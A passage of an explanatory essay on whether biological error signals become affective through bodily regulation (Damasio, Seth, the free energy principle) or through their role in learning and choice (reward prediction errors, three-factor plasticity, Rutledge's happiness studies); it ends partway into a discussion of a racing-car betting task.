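# Bodily Stakes or Learning Machinery: What Makes Biological Error Signals Affective

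## Error signals, learning and bodily regulation

Affect is feeling that is good or bad to the one who has it, such as pain, hunger, relief or joy. Psychologists call this goodness or badness valence. Pain and hunger have negative valence, while relief and joy have positive valence. Many mental states have little or no valence. For example, a person can notice that a wall is grey without liking or disliking it.

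Brains also depend on error signals, which are quantities in a nervous system that represent the gap between what was expected or required and what occurred. Some of these signals change synapses, the connections through which one neuron acts on another, and some seem to come with feeling. *A link between age, affect, and predictions?* describes a gambling task in which Rutledge and colleagues found that people's happiness ratings rose after better-than-expected outcomes and fell after worse ones. A drug that raised dopamine levels made the effect larger. Yet much error correction happens without any reported feeling, such as the reflexes that hold blood pressure steady when someone stands up.

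Researchers disagree about what makes a signal affective. Some, including the neurologist Antonio Damasio and the neuroscientist Anil Seth, trace valence to the regulation of a living body that can fail. On the strict version of this position, the stakes view, something counts as affect only if it belongs to such regulation. On the rival learning-signal view, an evaluative signal is affective if it has the right role in learning and choice, whatever it regulates.

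### The reward prediction error

The error signal that figures most in this dispute is the reward prediction error: the reward received plus the discounted value now expected, minus the value expected before. In symbols:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the animal's previous situation, s′ is its current one, and r is the reward that arrived in between. V(s) is the value of situation s, meaning the total reward the animal can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. The formula comes from temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto introduced in the 1980s (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026, *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*).

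Suppose a tone always comes one step before a drop of juice worth 1, and γ is 0.9. On the first trial the monkey expects nothing, so the juice gives δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = +1. After many trials the tone has a value of 1. The juice now gives δ = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and if the experimenter withholds it, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The monkey still cannot predict the tone, so the positive error occurs there instead, with δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9.

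Dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave much like this. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reports that they respond to a better-than-predicted reward with a short burst of firing and to a worse-than-predicted one with a slightly longer dip. A reward that comes exactly as predicted leaves their firing unchanged. There is also causal evidence from an effect called blocking. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue predicts food, it learns almost nothing about a second cue added to the first, because the food is no longer a surprise. Dudhabhate and Costa describe how Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate dopamine neurons in that situation, and the rats did learn about the added cue.

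Dopamine activity matches δ well but not exactly. In the recordings that made the hypothesis famous, 55 to 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fitted it. Later work found dopamine release that climbs steadily as an animal nears a reward it fully expects, and dopamine responses when one reward replaces another of similar size. Dopamine also supports some learning that involves no reward. *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* found that bursts to the cue appeared after about 25 trials with the reward omitted, and dips to the omission only after about 107, whereas in the standard model the two develop together or the dips come first. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field may be moving towards a substantially different theory. The basic pattern of bursts and dips is among the most replicated findings in neuroscience, but these mismatches weaken an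 argument that uses dopamine to link δ to feeling.

The formula also works with any number supplied as the reward, r. Schultz says natural rewards are the foods and drinks that keep an animal alive, but he also counts money as a reward.

### From an error to a changed synapse

For an error to have any lasting effect, something in the brain must change. In the classic account, which goes back to the psychologist Donald Hebb, a synapse changes when the neurons on its two sides are active together. That account has two factors, and neither carries any information about whether things went well. A three-factor rule adds it:

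Δw = η · e · M

A synapse of strength w changes by Δw = η × e × M. The learning rate η sets the size of the steps, the eligibility trace e is a fading chemical mark that joint activity leaves at the synapse, and M is a signal that the brain broadcasts to many synapses at once. If η = 0.1, e = 0.5 and M = +0.8, the synapse gains 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.04. If M = −0.8, it loses 0.04. If M is zero, nothing changes, however active the neurons have been. A synapse with no trace doesn't change either, whatever the value of M. When M carries an error, this is error-gated plasticity, in which the error determines whether synapses change and in which direction, and the trace determines which ones change.

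For decades the eligibility trace was mostly a theoretical idea. It had to last between 200 milliseconds and 2 seconds, long enough to connect a movement with the reward that follows it and short enough not to credit earlier failed attempts. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* (Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues, 2018) reviews the experiments that looked for it. In one of them, Yagishita and colleagues studied neurons of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain that receives dense dopamine input. They released the transmitter glutamate at a single synapse, made the receiving neuron fire just afterwards, and repeated the pairing ten times in a second. Then they stimulated the dopamine fibres at various delays. The synapse grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to about a second after it ended. Dopamine that came two seconds early or four seconds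 late had no effect.

Chemicals other than dopamine can also act as M, and separate ones can carry positive and negative signals. In slices of visual cortex, He and colleagues found that noradrenaline strengthened synapses if it arrived within five seconds of one order of pairing, while serotonin weakened them if it arrived within two and a half seconds of the reverse order.

The rule doesn't specify where M comes from. *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules* (Frémaux and Gerstner, 2016) calls M extrinsic because neither the synapse nor either of its two neurons generates it. M can be reward, reward minus some baseline, or novelty, and Gerstner and colleagues add surprise and attention. If M is +0.8, the synapse gains 0.04 whether that value comes from food reaching a starving rat, an unfamiliar object in its cage, or an experimenter's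 electrode.

The rule leaves out the source of M, which is what counts on the stakes view. The learning-signal view has a different problem, because not every M is evaluative. M can signal surprise, for example, and a surprise of any size can be pleasant or nasty. Gerstner and colleagues also allow for rules in which each neuron receives its own error, as when a network learns to match a target. Such an error can weaken one neuron's inputs without marking the outcome as bad for the animal. This is why the definition of the learning-signal view includes the word "evaluative" and requires the signal to have the right role in choice as well as in learning.

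### Blood glucose and the regulated body

Blood glucose illustrates the other kind of error, the gap between what a body needs and what it has. In a healthy adult who has not eaten for some hours, blood glucose stays near 5 millimoles per litre, which is the set point, the level to which regulation returns it. When glucose falls below the set point, the pancreas releases the hormone glucagon, and the liver releases stored sugar into the blood. When glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases insulin, and muscle and fat take up the sugar. Homeostasis is the process of keeping bodily variables, such as temperature and blood glucose, within the range that life requires. If it fails badly enough, the person loses consciousness and can die. A system has bodily stakes, as the stakes view requires, if its continued existence depends on keeping its own bodily variables within limits.

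A body that waits for an error before correcting it regulates itself slowly. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, point out that animals secrete insulin before a meal begins, when there is no excess sugar to correct. Regulation that acts on a predicted need before the regulated variable has changed is called allostasis. Some writers use the term more broadly. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* also applies it to variables whose best level shifts with circumstances, such as blood pressure, which has to vary more than blood oxygen does.

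The brain needs information about the body to regulate it. Interoception is the nervous system's sensing of the body's internal condition. Glucoreceptors sense glucose, and *Immunoception* lists them alongside receptors for pressure, salt concentration and other chemicals. The brain integrates their signals at both conscious and unconscious levels. For example, people usually don't notice their blood sugar rising and falling throughout the day. Interoception is therefore not a kind of feeling, although hunger and nausea may depend on it.

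Glucagon and insulin also correct blood glucose without learning. The pancreas can respond to the same shortfall in the same way a thousand times without any synapse growing stronger. Learning is involved when an animal finds out which foods, places or actions correct the shortfall. Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reinforcement learning combines regulation with learning by computing the reward r from the reduction of bodily need.

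Homeostatic plasticity sounds similar to bodily homeostasis, but it is a different process, by which neurons stabilise their own firing. Hebbian learning is unstable on its own, because strengthening a synapse makes joint activity more likely, which strengthens the synapse again. Feighan, Thakare and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and divergence of molecular mechanisms in Hebbian and homeostatic plasticity*, describe one remedy, synaptic scaling. When experimenters silence neurons for a long period with the toxin tetrodotoxin, the neurons strengthen all their excitatory synapses. When a drug keeps the neurons overactive, they weaken those synapses. Scaling preserves the ratios between synaptic strengths, along with any information stored in those ratios. For example, strengths of 0.2 and 0.4 might become 0.3 and 0.6.

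The same kind of recovery happens in living animals. *Variance and invariance of neuronal long-term representations* reports that Hengen and colleagues closed one eye of young rats. Firing dropped in the visual cortex supplied by that eye, then returned to its earlier level while the eye was still shut.

Synaptic scaling controls a neuron's firing rate, not glucose, temperature or anything else that an animal must keep in range by eating, drinking or finding shelter. It even occurs outside any animal, in neurons grown in a dish. Read literally, the definition of error-gated plasticity would include scaling, because a gap between required and actual firing changes synapses. But that gap concerns only the neuron's own firing and is not a measure of whether any outcome or action is better or worse. Neither view gives a reason to call it affective. From here on, "homeostasis" on its own means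 the bodily kind.

### Where the two views part

Error-gated plasticity and bodily stakes can each be present or absent, which makes four cases. One is a program that has error-gated plasticity but no bodily stakes, with connection weights in place of synapses. Dudhabhate and Costa note that temporal-difference learning has trained programs to play backgammon and chess at master level.

| | Bodily stakes present | Bodily stakes absent |
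| --- | --- | --- |
| **Error-gated plasticity present** | A rat learning which lever brings food. Stakes view: can be affective. Learning-signal view: affective. | A program learning backgammon from prediction errors. Stakes view: not affective. Learning-signal view: affective, if the signal has the right role. |
| **Error-gated plasticity absent** | An animal correcting its glucose by fixed reflexes. Stakes view: can be affective. Learning-signal view: no ground for calling it affective. | A thermostat. Not affective on either view. |

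The learning-signal view thus places affect in the upper row, and the stakes view confines it to the left-hand column. The stakes view holds that bodily stakes are necessary for affect. It doesn't claim that they are sufficient, which would imply that bacteria and oak trees have feelings. The learning-signal view treats a learning signal as sufficient for affect but leaves open whether affect requires one. An animal that had lost all capacity to learn might therefore still feel hunger, particularly if the hunger went on steering its choices. The two views contradict each other only over the upper right-hand cell, error-gated plasticity without bodily stakes. A combined view, on which affect needs a learning signal about the body's needs, excludes that cell too and allows affect only in the upper left.

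The table classifies whole systems, which hides a difficulty for the stakes view. A chess player who has just lost belongs in the left-hand column because she is alive, but none of her bodily variables has moved towards danger. Defenders of the stakes view have to explain how her disappointment is part of regulating her body.

Arguments about the disputed cell often mistakenly treat three different claims as one. *Pain Asymbolia as Depersonalization for Pain Experience* states that bodily sensing and affect have a common basis in allostatic regulation. This could be a historical claim that feeling evolved because it helped animals regulate their bodies. That may well be true, but a trait's original function doesn't limit what it can do later. Feathers, for example, probably kept animals warm before any of them flew, but wings still work when an animal doesn't need the warmth.

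It could also be the causal claim that signals from the body produce feeling. There is direct evidence for this, although *Can Interoception Improve the Pragmatic Search for Biomarkers in Psychiatry?* states that these signals give rise to urges and emotions only "under certain conditions". Low blood sugar can put a person in a bad mood, but so can bad financial news. Evidence that bodily signals cause feeling therefore does not show that nothing else could.

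The remaining claim is that bodily stakes are necessary for feeling. Of the three claims, only this one settles the upper right-hand cell, and it is by far the hardest to test. Every laboratory animal has bodily stakes, so no animal experiment can remove them and check whether feeling remains. Experimenters can, however, separate a particular feeling from a particular need, or a particular kind of learning from any feeling.

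## Damasio and Seth: feeling as the regulation of a living body

Antonio Damasio and Anil Seth both explain why feelings are good or bad by appealing to the regulation that keeps a body alive. Damasio begins with the nerves that serve the body's interior, and Seth with a theory of perception. Both give good reasons to think that this regulation shapes feeling, but it is less clear whether either gives a reason to think that nothing could feel good or bad without it.

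### Damasio's homeostatic feelings

Damasio uses "homeostatic feelings" to mean experiences of how well or badly the body is working, such as hunger, pain and well-being. In Nautilus' *I Feel, Therefore I Am*, an extract from his 2021 book *Feeling & Knowing*, he compares such a feeling to an examination grade, because how pleasant or unpleasant it is indicates how well the animal is staying alive. Damasio thinks that, strictly speaking, people feel only their own bodies. A landscape they see can seem pleasant because the sight sets off bodily reactions that they do feel.

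Damasio calls many of those reactions "emotions" and distinguishes them from "feelings". When someone meets a bear, the heart speeds up, the adrenal glands release adrenaline and cortisol, and the face shows fear. These changes make up the emotion. Nerves then carry signals about them to the brain, which maps the body's condition. The feeling is the experience that accompanies those maps. Thirst follows the same sequence but starts inside the body. When the blood becomes too concentrated, the mouth dries, the kidneys retain water, and the person feels thirsty.

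Damasio can apply this sequence to the chess player who has just lost. Bad news also triggers bodily reactions, including a rise in blood pressure. On his account, her disappointment is the experience of her body in that altered state.

That explains how her body is involved, but not why the feeling is bad. The heart also beats faster in delight, and a brief rise in blood pressure doesn't harm a healthy person. Damasio holds that body states are good or bad from the standpoint of homeostasis, and by that standard hers is hardly bad. He also thinks conditioning can extend homeostatic goals to things like money and power, so perhaps she has learned to treat winning as something she needs. But if a learned value can make an experience unpleasant while the body is safe, then learning partly explains its valence.

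### Direct contact between nerves and body

A stomach cramp is much harder to distinguish from the feeling of it than a tree is from the sight of it, and Damasio thinks the anatomy of interoception explains why. Most interoceptive nerve fibres lack myelin, the fatty sheath that insulates many other fibres, so chemicals in the surrounding tissue can alter their firing. Other neurons can also influence them along their length, away from the usual synapses at the end. The barrier that normally separates blood from nervous tissue is also missing in some places, such as the area postrema, a small brainstem region whose neurons detect chemicals in the blood directly. The brain in turn acts on the heart, gut and glands. Damasio concludes that interoception mixes bodily and neural signals and is more than a representation of the body inside the brain.

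The anatomy makes it likely that body chemistry affects feeling. It does less to explain why a signal travelling along such fibres should be pleasant or unpleasant. The fibres from the nose to the brain also lack myelin, yet Damasio classes smell with sight and hearing, as a sense that can cause feelings but is not itself a feeling. In the Nautilus extract he concedes that it is unclear how molecules acting on receptors account for the quality of a feeling.

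Damasio looks for feelings in regions that contain an orderly map of the body, such as certain brainstem nuclei and the insula, a fold of cortex that receives signals from the internal organs. Neither the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the dopamine neurons that signal reward prediction errors, nor the nucleus accumbens appears to have such a map. Damasio thinks regions without one may affect feeling indirectly, by altering the state of the body. On that account, the happiness that Rutledge and colleagues measured after an unexpected win should depend on a change in the winner's body, or at least in the brain's map of it. Evidence that happiness followed the prediction error while the body and its map stayed the same would seriously challenge Damasio's view.

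### What feeling adds to regulation

In Damasio's account, regulation is older than feeling. Bodies adjust heart rate, hormone levels and immune responses without any experience, and he thinks nervous systems had maps of the body before any animal felt anything. Feeling then spread because it improved regulation. Pain and pleasure force an animal to attend to its condition, and they help it learn which circumstances changed that condition so that it can anticipate them. For example, vomiting gets rid of a poisonous berry, but an animal that also feels ill can learn to avoid the bush it came from.

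For Damasio, then, valence is useful for learning but comes from the state of the body, which was already good or bad for the animal before it had learned anything. This reverses the learning-signal view, which explains valence by its role in learning.

A defender of the learning-signal view can nevertheless use Damasio's history against him. The control of blood pressure is unfelt, but its stakes are as high as those of hunger. The nervous system detects and corrects errors in blood pressure, and the animal dies if the correction fails. When Damasio turns to felt regulation, he adds attention, learning and flexible choice. If those make the difference between felt and unfelt regulation, then bodily stakes cannot explain why some regulation is felt, because unfelt regulation has them too.

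Damasio can reply that a benefit of feeling need not be what feeling consists of. Sight helps animals find food, but finding food isn't what makes an experience visual. The reply is fair, but he then needs another explanation of how an unfelt map becomes a felt one. He accepts that researchers have not fully identified the conditions for this, but he suggests that two factors matter, the intensity of the bodily change and the animal's level of wakefulness, neither of which has much to do with stakes.

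Damasio's account supports some parts of the stakes view better than others. It fits well with the historical claim that feeling evolved because it helped animals regulate their bodies, although nobody can check this by observing the first feelings. The causal claim, that bodily signals produce feeling, has better evidence, since anatomists can trace the nerves. The claim that bodily stakes are necessary rests mostly on his definition of feelings as experiences of body states, which rules out feeling without a body. But this definition gives no reason why an experience of something other than the body couldn't be good or bad to the one who has it.

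Two other researchers give accounts close to Damasio's. The neuroanatomist Bud Craig studied one of the pathways that Damasio relies on, which carries signals about temperature, pain and body chemistry from most tissues through the spinal cord towards the insula. Craig thought human feelings depend on the insula, whereas Damasio thinks they probably arise in the brainstem, with the cortex contributing but not essential. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives prediction a larger role. She argues that the brain manages the body by forecasting its needs, and that affect is a coarse summary of how the body is doing. People experience that summary as anger or sadness by applying concepts they have learned. Seth builds on similar ideas about prediction.

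### Seth's route from perception to valence

Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, starts from the idea that perception is inference. Sensory signals are ambiguous, so the brain has to estimate what caused them. It predicts the signals it should receive, compares its predictions with the signals that arrive, and revises its estimate to reduce the difference. A person consciously perceives the content of the resulting "best guess".

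The difference between predicted and actual signals is a sensory prediction error, which is not the same thing as a reward prediction error. If you expect a blue car and see a red one, there is a sensory error even if you have no preference between the colours. In a simple case, the brain combines what it expected with what it senses like this:

estimate = expectation + K × (signal − expectation)

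K is a number between 0 and 1 that increases with the reliability of the signal. Suppose the brain expects blood glucose to be 5 millimoles per litre and the receptors indicate 4. If expectation and signal are equally reliable, K is 0.5 and the estimate is 5 + 0.5 × (4 − 5) = 4.5. If the signal is three times as reliable as the expectation, K is 0.75 and the estimate is 4.25.

The brain can also reduce the error by acting. It can hold the expectation at 5 and have the liver release sugar, or get the animal to eat, until the signal reaches 5. Theorists call this active inference. The expectation now works as a set point, and the error leads to regulation instead of a revised estimate. Seth distinguishes epistemic inference, which works out what is there, from instrumental inference, which keeps something under control. He thinks inference about the body's interior is mainly instrumental. An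 animal needs an accurate estimate of its blood glucose only to help keep it within safe limits. Prediction improves control, as when the body releases insulin before a meal, so Seth suggests that predictive perception may have evolved for the sake of allostasis.

He uses this distinction to explain why emotions and visual experiences are so different. Visual predictions are for working out what is where, and visual experience is full of objects laid out in space. Because predictions about the body are for keeping it alive, emotions have no shape or location and are mostly experiences of things going well or badly.

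The match is suggestive, but many control processes involve no valence. According to active inference, the brain moves an arm much as it corrects glucose, by predicting the signals the arm would send from its new position and acting until they arrive. Reaching for a cup usually feels neither good nor bad. Restricting the explanation to variables on which survival depends would not solve the problem, because blood pressure is such a variable and people normally don't feel it adjust when they stand up. Seth himself uses this adjustment as an example of allostasis.

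Seth adds a condition that might help separate felt from unfelt regulation. He thinks each conscious experience brings together many kinds of signal from the body and the surroundings to coordinate regulation with action that matters for survival. Standing up requires little of this, while hunger requires a lot because a hungry animal has to decide where to look for food and what risks to take. This way of separating them is plausible, but it makes choice part of the explanation and so moves Seth towards the combined view.

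Pleasure poses a separate difficulty for Seth's explanation, which suits the unpleasantness of hunger better than the enjoyment of a meal. If the set point for glucose is 5, levels of 4 and 6 are both errors, and regulation can do no better than eliminate the error. A reward prediction error, by contrast, can indicate that an outcome was better or worse than expected. To account for enjoyment, Seth would need another quantity, such as the speed at which the error is shrinking, and his general link between valence and control doesn't supply one.

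Seth and Damasio also disagree about how feeling relates to the body. Seth treats feelings as perceptual estimates, while Damasio denies that interoception is merely perception. On Seth's account, if a woman's brain wrongly estimates that her heart is racing, she should feel as though it is racing. Damasio's emphasis on direct contact between brain and body suggests that her actual heartbeat should have more influence on what she feels, although he allows that the brain can sometimes change its map of the body without changing the body first.

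Their theories also differ in scope. Damasio thinks that feeling gave rise to consciousness and that the visual system alone would produce no experience. Seth offers a single theory of all conscious experience, in which valence is characteristic of emotion and mood. He comes closest to Damasio when he speculates that all experience rests on a formless feeling of being alive.

### From regulation to living material

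Seth's argument so far could in principle apply to a machine that predicted and controlled its own internal variables. To distinguish brains from such a machine, he turns to what brains are made of. Neurons have to keep themselves alive, and this may affect how they signal. The neuroscientists Chaitanya Chintaluri and Tim Vogels have proposed that some neurons fire apparently spontaneous spikes to stop harmful products of metabolism from building up. If they are right, a neuron's upkeep and its signalling are partly the same activity, so replacing the neuron without changing what it does would also require replacing its metabolism.

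Living things also make themselves. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-production", for systems that continually regenerate their own components and maintain a boundary with their surroundings. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. A car factory does not produce its own parts in this way. Seth infers that what a living system does cannot be separated from what it is, whereas a program can run on many different computers.

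All living cells maintain themselves, including neurons in both the visual cortex and the insula, so cellular self-maintenance cannot explain why moods are good or bad while most sights are neutral. It could still matter for affect if consciousness in general required it, since every affective state is conscious.

Seth calls humans "beast machines", adapting a phrase from Descartes, and distinguishes two versions of the idea. His epistemic claim is that we can understand human experience only by considering that we are living, self-sustaining organisms. His ontological claim is that consciousness depends in some stronger way on living material. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second. Similarly, explaining the arrangement of letters on a phone's keyboard requires mentioning typewriters, but the phone works without typewriter parts.

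Seth considers the epistemic claim easier to defend, though it depends on accepting predictive processing, his starting theory of perception, as a useful framework. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he writes that he has no knock-down argument for the wider view that life is necessary for consciousness, and that most researchers don't share this view. He doesn't claim that everything alive is conscious, and he allows that living systems might be made of something other than carbon.

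### The free energy principle as a bridge

To support the ontological claim, Seth has to connect the prediction errors behind experience with the processes that keep a cell alive. He looks for this connection in the free energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston has developed since 2005.

The principle starts from the fact that an organism can survive in only a few of the conditions that its matter could be in. A mammal's body stays close to 37°C, for example, and it dies if it moves far from there. In a model of a healthy mammal, signals of normal temperature are therefore probable and signals of extreme temperature improbable. Theorists measure how improbable a sensory signal s is by its surprisal:

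surprisal = −ln p(s)

If the model assigns normal temperature signals a probability of 0.9, their surprisal is about 0.1. Signals of a deadly fever, with a probability of 0.001, have a surprisal of about 6.9. An organism that keeps its average surprisal low mostly stays in the conditions typical of its kind.

The organism has no direct way to measure surprisal, because that would mean taking account of every possible cause of its sensory signals. Free energy, F, is a substitute that it could in principle obtain from the signals and its own estimates:

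F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the organism's estimate of the causes is from the best possible estimate. It is never negative, so F is never lower than the surprisal. Under some standard mathematical assumptions, an organism reduces F, its free energy, by reducing its sensory prediction errors. This would link perception to survival, because an organism that reduces these errors would also tend to stay in the conditions in which it can live.

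Seth also links free energy to metabolism. In physics, free energy is the energy in a system that is available to do work. He cites several results that relate this quantity to statistical free energy, including Landauer's principle, which sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information. He suggests that metabolism, self-production and perception may all reduce what is in some physical sense the same quantity.

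But Landauer's minimum also applies to pocket calculators, so it cannot show what is special about living things. The free energy principle is even less specific to life. *A Tale of Two Principles* notes that some supporters of the principle present it as a theory of every "thing". A pebble stays in its typical states far more reliably than a mouse does, yet it does nothing to keep itself in existence.

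Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022), in *Laying down a forking path*, argue that the principle, as it stands, is in tension with the theory of autopoiesis. Supporters of the principle describe an organism's boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates inside from outside statistically. Anyone who knows the current values of those variables can learn nothing more about the inside by examining the outside. Di Paolo and colleagues object that a system can have such a boundary without having made it, whereas a cell produces its own membrane. They also object that the principle assumes a steady state. Living things develop, and a tadpole that kept to the states typical of tadpoles would never become a frog. Which states are normal for an organism depends on its history.

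The philosopher Kathryn Nave concentrates on self-production. According to *A Drive to Survive* (Nave, 2025), the central move of the free energy principle is to treat self-preservation as the repetition of a "most likely" pattern of activity. New Books Network's *Kathryn Nave, "A Drive to Survive"* summarises her objection that this is inadequate for organisms, which are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism. A guided missile that can no longer correct its course by feedback is still a missile, whereas a cell breaks down if its metabolism fails for long. In *Every body's gotta eat* (2022), Nave had already criticised defining organisms by a set of stable variables. If she is right, a list of variables such as temperature and glucose describes some of what a body needs but leaves out that the body has to keep making itself.

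Godfrey-Smith (2025), another critic, shares Seth's belief that biology matters for consciousness. *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction* describes a male funnel-web spider that lives in a den and ambushes passing prey. Staying there keeps his sensory input predictable, but no female will come to him, so he has to leave and face uncertainty to mate. Seth has answered similar cases by pointing out that living things must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a way of keeping anything the same, and the spider doesn't need to leave his den to maintain homeostasis.

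Godfrey-Smith also uses the example of corals, many of which release their eggs and sperm into the sea all at once. A coral can time this well or badly, but it never receives a signal about the result, so better timing cannot reduce its later prediction errors. He thinks "prediction" would be only a metaphor if one said that natural selection registers the outcome across the whole population.

The spider example is also awkward for Damasio. He counts sexual desire and the care of offspring among the reactions that serve homeostasis, yet mating and raising young often harm an animal's own body. If those activities feel good or bad, regulation of that body doesn't obviously explain why.

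In his target article, Seth acknowledges that the principle's larger claims and its relation to autopoiesis are still disputed, citing Di Paolo and Nave. He also responds to the worry that prediction and error correction are just computations that any computer could carry out. He argues that in organisms they are continuous physical processes that probably depend on the material they occur in, and that an algorithm only approximates them.

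But a continuous physical process need not belong to anything alive. Seth's own example of regulation without computation is the governor of a steam engine, in which two heavy balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up, closing a valve. The governor regulates the engine continuously and physically, but it doesn't produce itself. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Kleiner criticizes Seth's whole argument on similar grounds, saying that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems.

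These criticisms leave open whether life matters to feeling. Nave and Godfrey-Smith both think that living organisation is important but that prediction is the wrong way to describe it. Their criticisms leave Seth without a secure step from the error signals behind emotion to the self-production of cells. His ontological claim, the part of his argument that would make life necessary for affect, needs that step or a replacement. His historical suggestion that predictive perception evolved to keep bodies alive doesn't depend on it, and neither does his causal account, on which predictions about the body give rise to emotional experience.

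Even a successful argument for the ontological claim would not establish the whole stakes view. It would show that only living things can be conscious, and so that an ordinary backgammon program has no affect. But the chess player is alive, and her disappointment could depend on living neurons while still getting its badness from an error signal about the game that plays no part in regulating her body.

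## The view that a signal's role in learning and choice is enough

If the chess player's disappointment is bad because of an error signal about the game, something must make that signal bad for her when many other error signals are neutral. Several philosophers and scientists look for the answer in the signal's effect on how she values the moves she made, and therefore on what she chooses next time. Few of them think that changing synapses is enough for feeling.

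### Pleasure as an error or as a value

The philosopher Timothy Schroeder explains reward through learning in his 2004 book *Three Faces of Desire*. According to a critical review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he holds that a brain signal is a reward signal if it follows the rules of reinforcement learning. Something is a reward because it tends to produce that signal, not because a person wants or enjoys it. On this account, to desire something for its own sake is to have a representation of it that can produce the signal without depending on a link to anything else. A banknote might lose this power once it no longer bought anything, while a friend's company might keep it.

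In Schroeder's account, dopamine neurons broadcast the reward signal, and pleasure normally follows when the signal reaches a region near the front of the cingulate cortex. Schroeder takes pleasure to be a conscious sensing that one's desires are being satisfied more than one expected, which makes it much like δ, the reward prediction error. But when a tone has come to predict the juice fully, δ is zero at the juice, and the juice presumably still tastes good. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder doesn't discuss fully expected pleasures or pleasantly relaxed moods. The reviewer also doubts the anatomy, because some midbrain dopamine neurons fire in response to pain, and because patients with cingulate damage had unstable emotions, sometimes with stronger pleasant and unpleasant ones, when Schroeder's proposal suggests they should have lost them.

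The philosopher Peter Carruthers avoids the problem of the expected juice by identifying valence with a value rather than an error. In *On Valence* (2023), he argues that valence represents adaptive value, roughly how good or bad something is for survival and reproduction. The representation is a rough magnitude, like the impression that one crowd is larger than another, and an animal can have it without any concept of goodness.

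On this account, valence plays a role in choice, learning and attention. Someone deciding between a walk and a film imagines each and feels some degree of pleasure or displeasure. If no existing goal interferes, she generally picks the option with the higher valence. Because people can weigh different kinds of pleasure and displeasure against each other, many researchers call valence a common currency for choice.

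Learning then uses the difference between two valences. Suppose a child expects an apple to give 5 units of pleasure and it gives 7. The error of +2 raises the value her brain stores for apples. Once she expects 7 and gets 7, the error is zero, but the apple is as pleasant as before. In the opening section's formula, her pleasure corresponds to r and her anticipation to V, while δ only corrects the anticipation.

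Carruthers can also account for the chess player directly. He treats goals as things that have acquired value, so progress towards a goal produces positive valence and frustration produces negative valence.

The idea of a common currency is disputed, however. *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* denies that a universal scale of value exists and proposes that people compare options only relative to particular goals, motives or states. *The Case for Value as a Common Currency in Decision-Making* defends the idea but acknowledges a further objection, that some processes lead to action without using value. If the critics are right, valence may still guide many choices, but it can't explain all of them.

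### Happiness in a gambling task

Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested which of these quantities people's feelings follow. They gave 26 people £20 each and scanned their brains while they made 150 choices between a guaranteed amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. Anyone who gambled waited six seconds for the result. After every two or three choices, participants moved a cursor along a line to show how happy they were at that moment, for a total of 63 ratings per person.

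The researchers fitted this equation to the ratings:

Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γ^(t−j) CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γ^(t−j) EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γ^(t−j) RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all trials j up to the current trial t. CR is a certain (guaranteed) reward the person chose, EV is the average payout of a gamble she chose, and RPE is what the gamble paid minus that average. The baseline is w₀, and the other weights set how strongly each quantity affects happiness. Here γ is a forgetting factor, not the discount factor of the earlier formula. It averaged 0.61, so £1 won five trials ago counted about 8 per cent (0.61⁵) as much as £1 won just now.

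A gamble between winning £2 and winning nothing has an average payout of £1, so a payout of £0 gives an error of −1. If the gamble is between losing £2 and losing nothing, the average is −£1, and the same £0 gives an error of +1. The model predicts that a payout of £0 will make people less happy in the first gamble and happier in the second.

All three weights were positive, and the weight on prediction errors was larger than the weight on expected values. On average, the model explained 47 per cent of the variation in a person's ratings. Participants earned about £28.50 during the task but were no happier at the end than at the start. Their happiness depended on whether recent results had beaten expectations, and hardly at all on their total earnings.

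Rutledge and colleagues found the same pattern in two more laboratory experiments and a phone game. In one experiment, 22 people could always see their total earnings, so their ratings were unlikely to be just guesses about how much they had won. In the other, 21 people saw only half of their gamble results. Choosing a gamble with a good average payout made them happier even when they never saw the result, so expected value affects feeling, as prediction error does. In the phone game, 18,420 unpaid players played for points and gave more than 200,000 ratings. FORRT's *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists a preregistered replication from 2021 that mostly confirmed the results.

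The study is good evidence that reported happiness follows prediction errors about money, and even about points that buy nothing. It can't show that the errors constitute the happiness. Activity in the ventral striatum, a major target of dopamine neurons, correlated with later ratings, but a test of whether this activity mediated the effect of the gambles on happiness was not significant. An unexpected win might also change the body, and the happiness might come from that change.

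Damasio could point to another scanner result. While people considered how happy they were, their answers correlated with activity in the right anterior insula but not in the ventral striatum. The insula is one of his body-mapping regions, so the study doesn't show that happiness can change while the body and its map stay the same. It doesn't confirm his account either, because insula activity doesn't prove that anything in the body had changed.

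Like any experiment on living people, this one also cannot show whether a system without a body would have felt anything.

The task also raises a question for the learning-signal view, because participants already knew the odds. They had nothing to learn from the errors, and the errors did not change how they played. Blain and Rutledge (2020), in *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, used a task in which learning mattered. Seventy-five people repeatedly bet on one of two racing cars. The screen showed the points offered for each car, which varied at random, but people had to learn from the results which car usually won.

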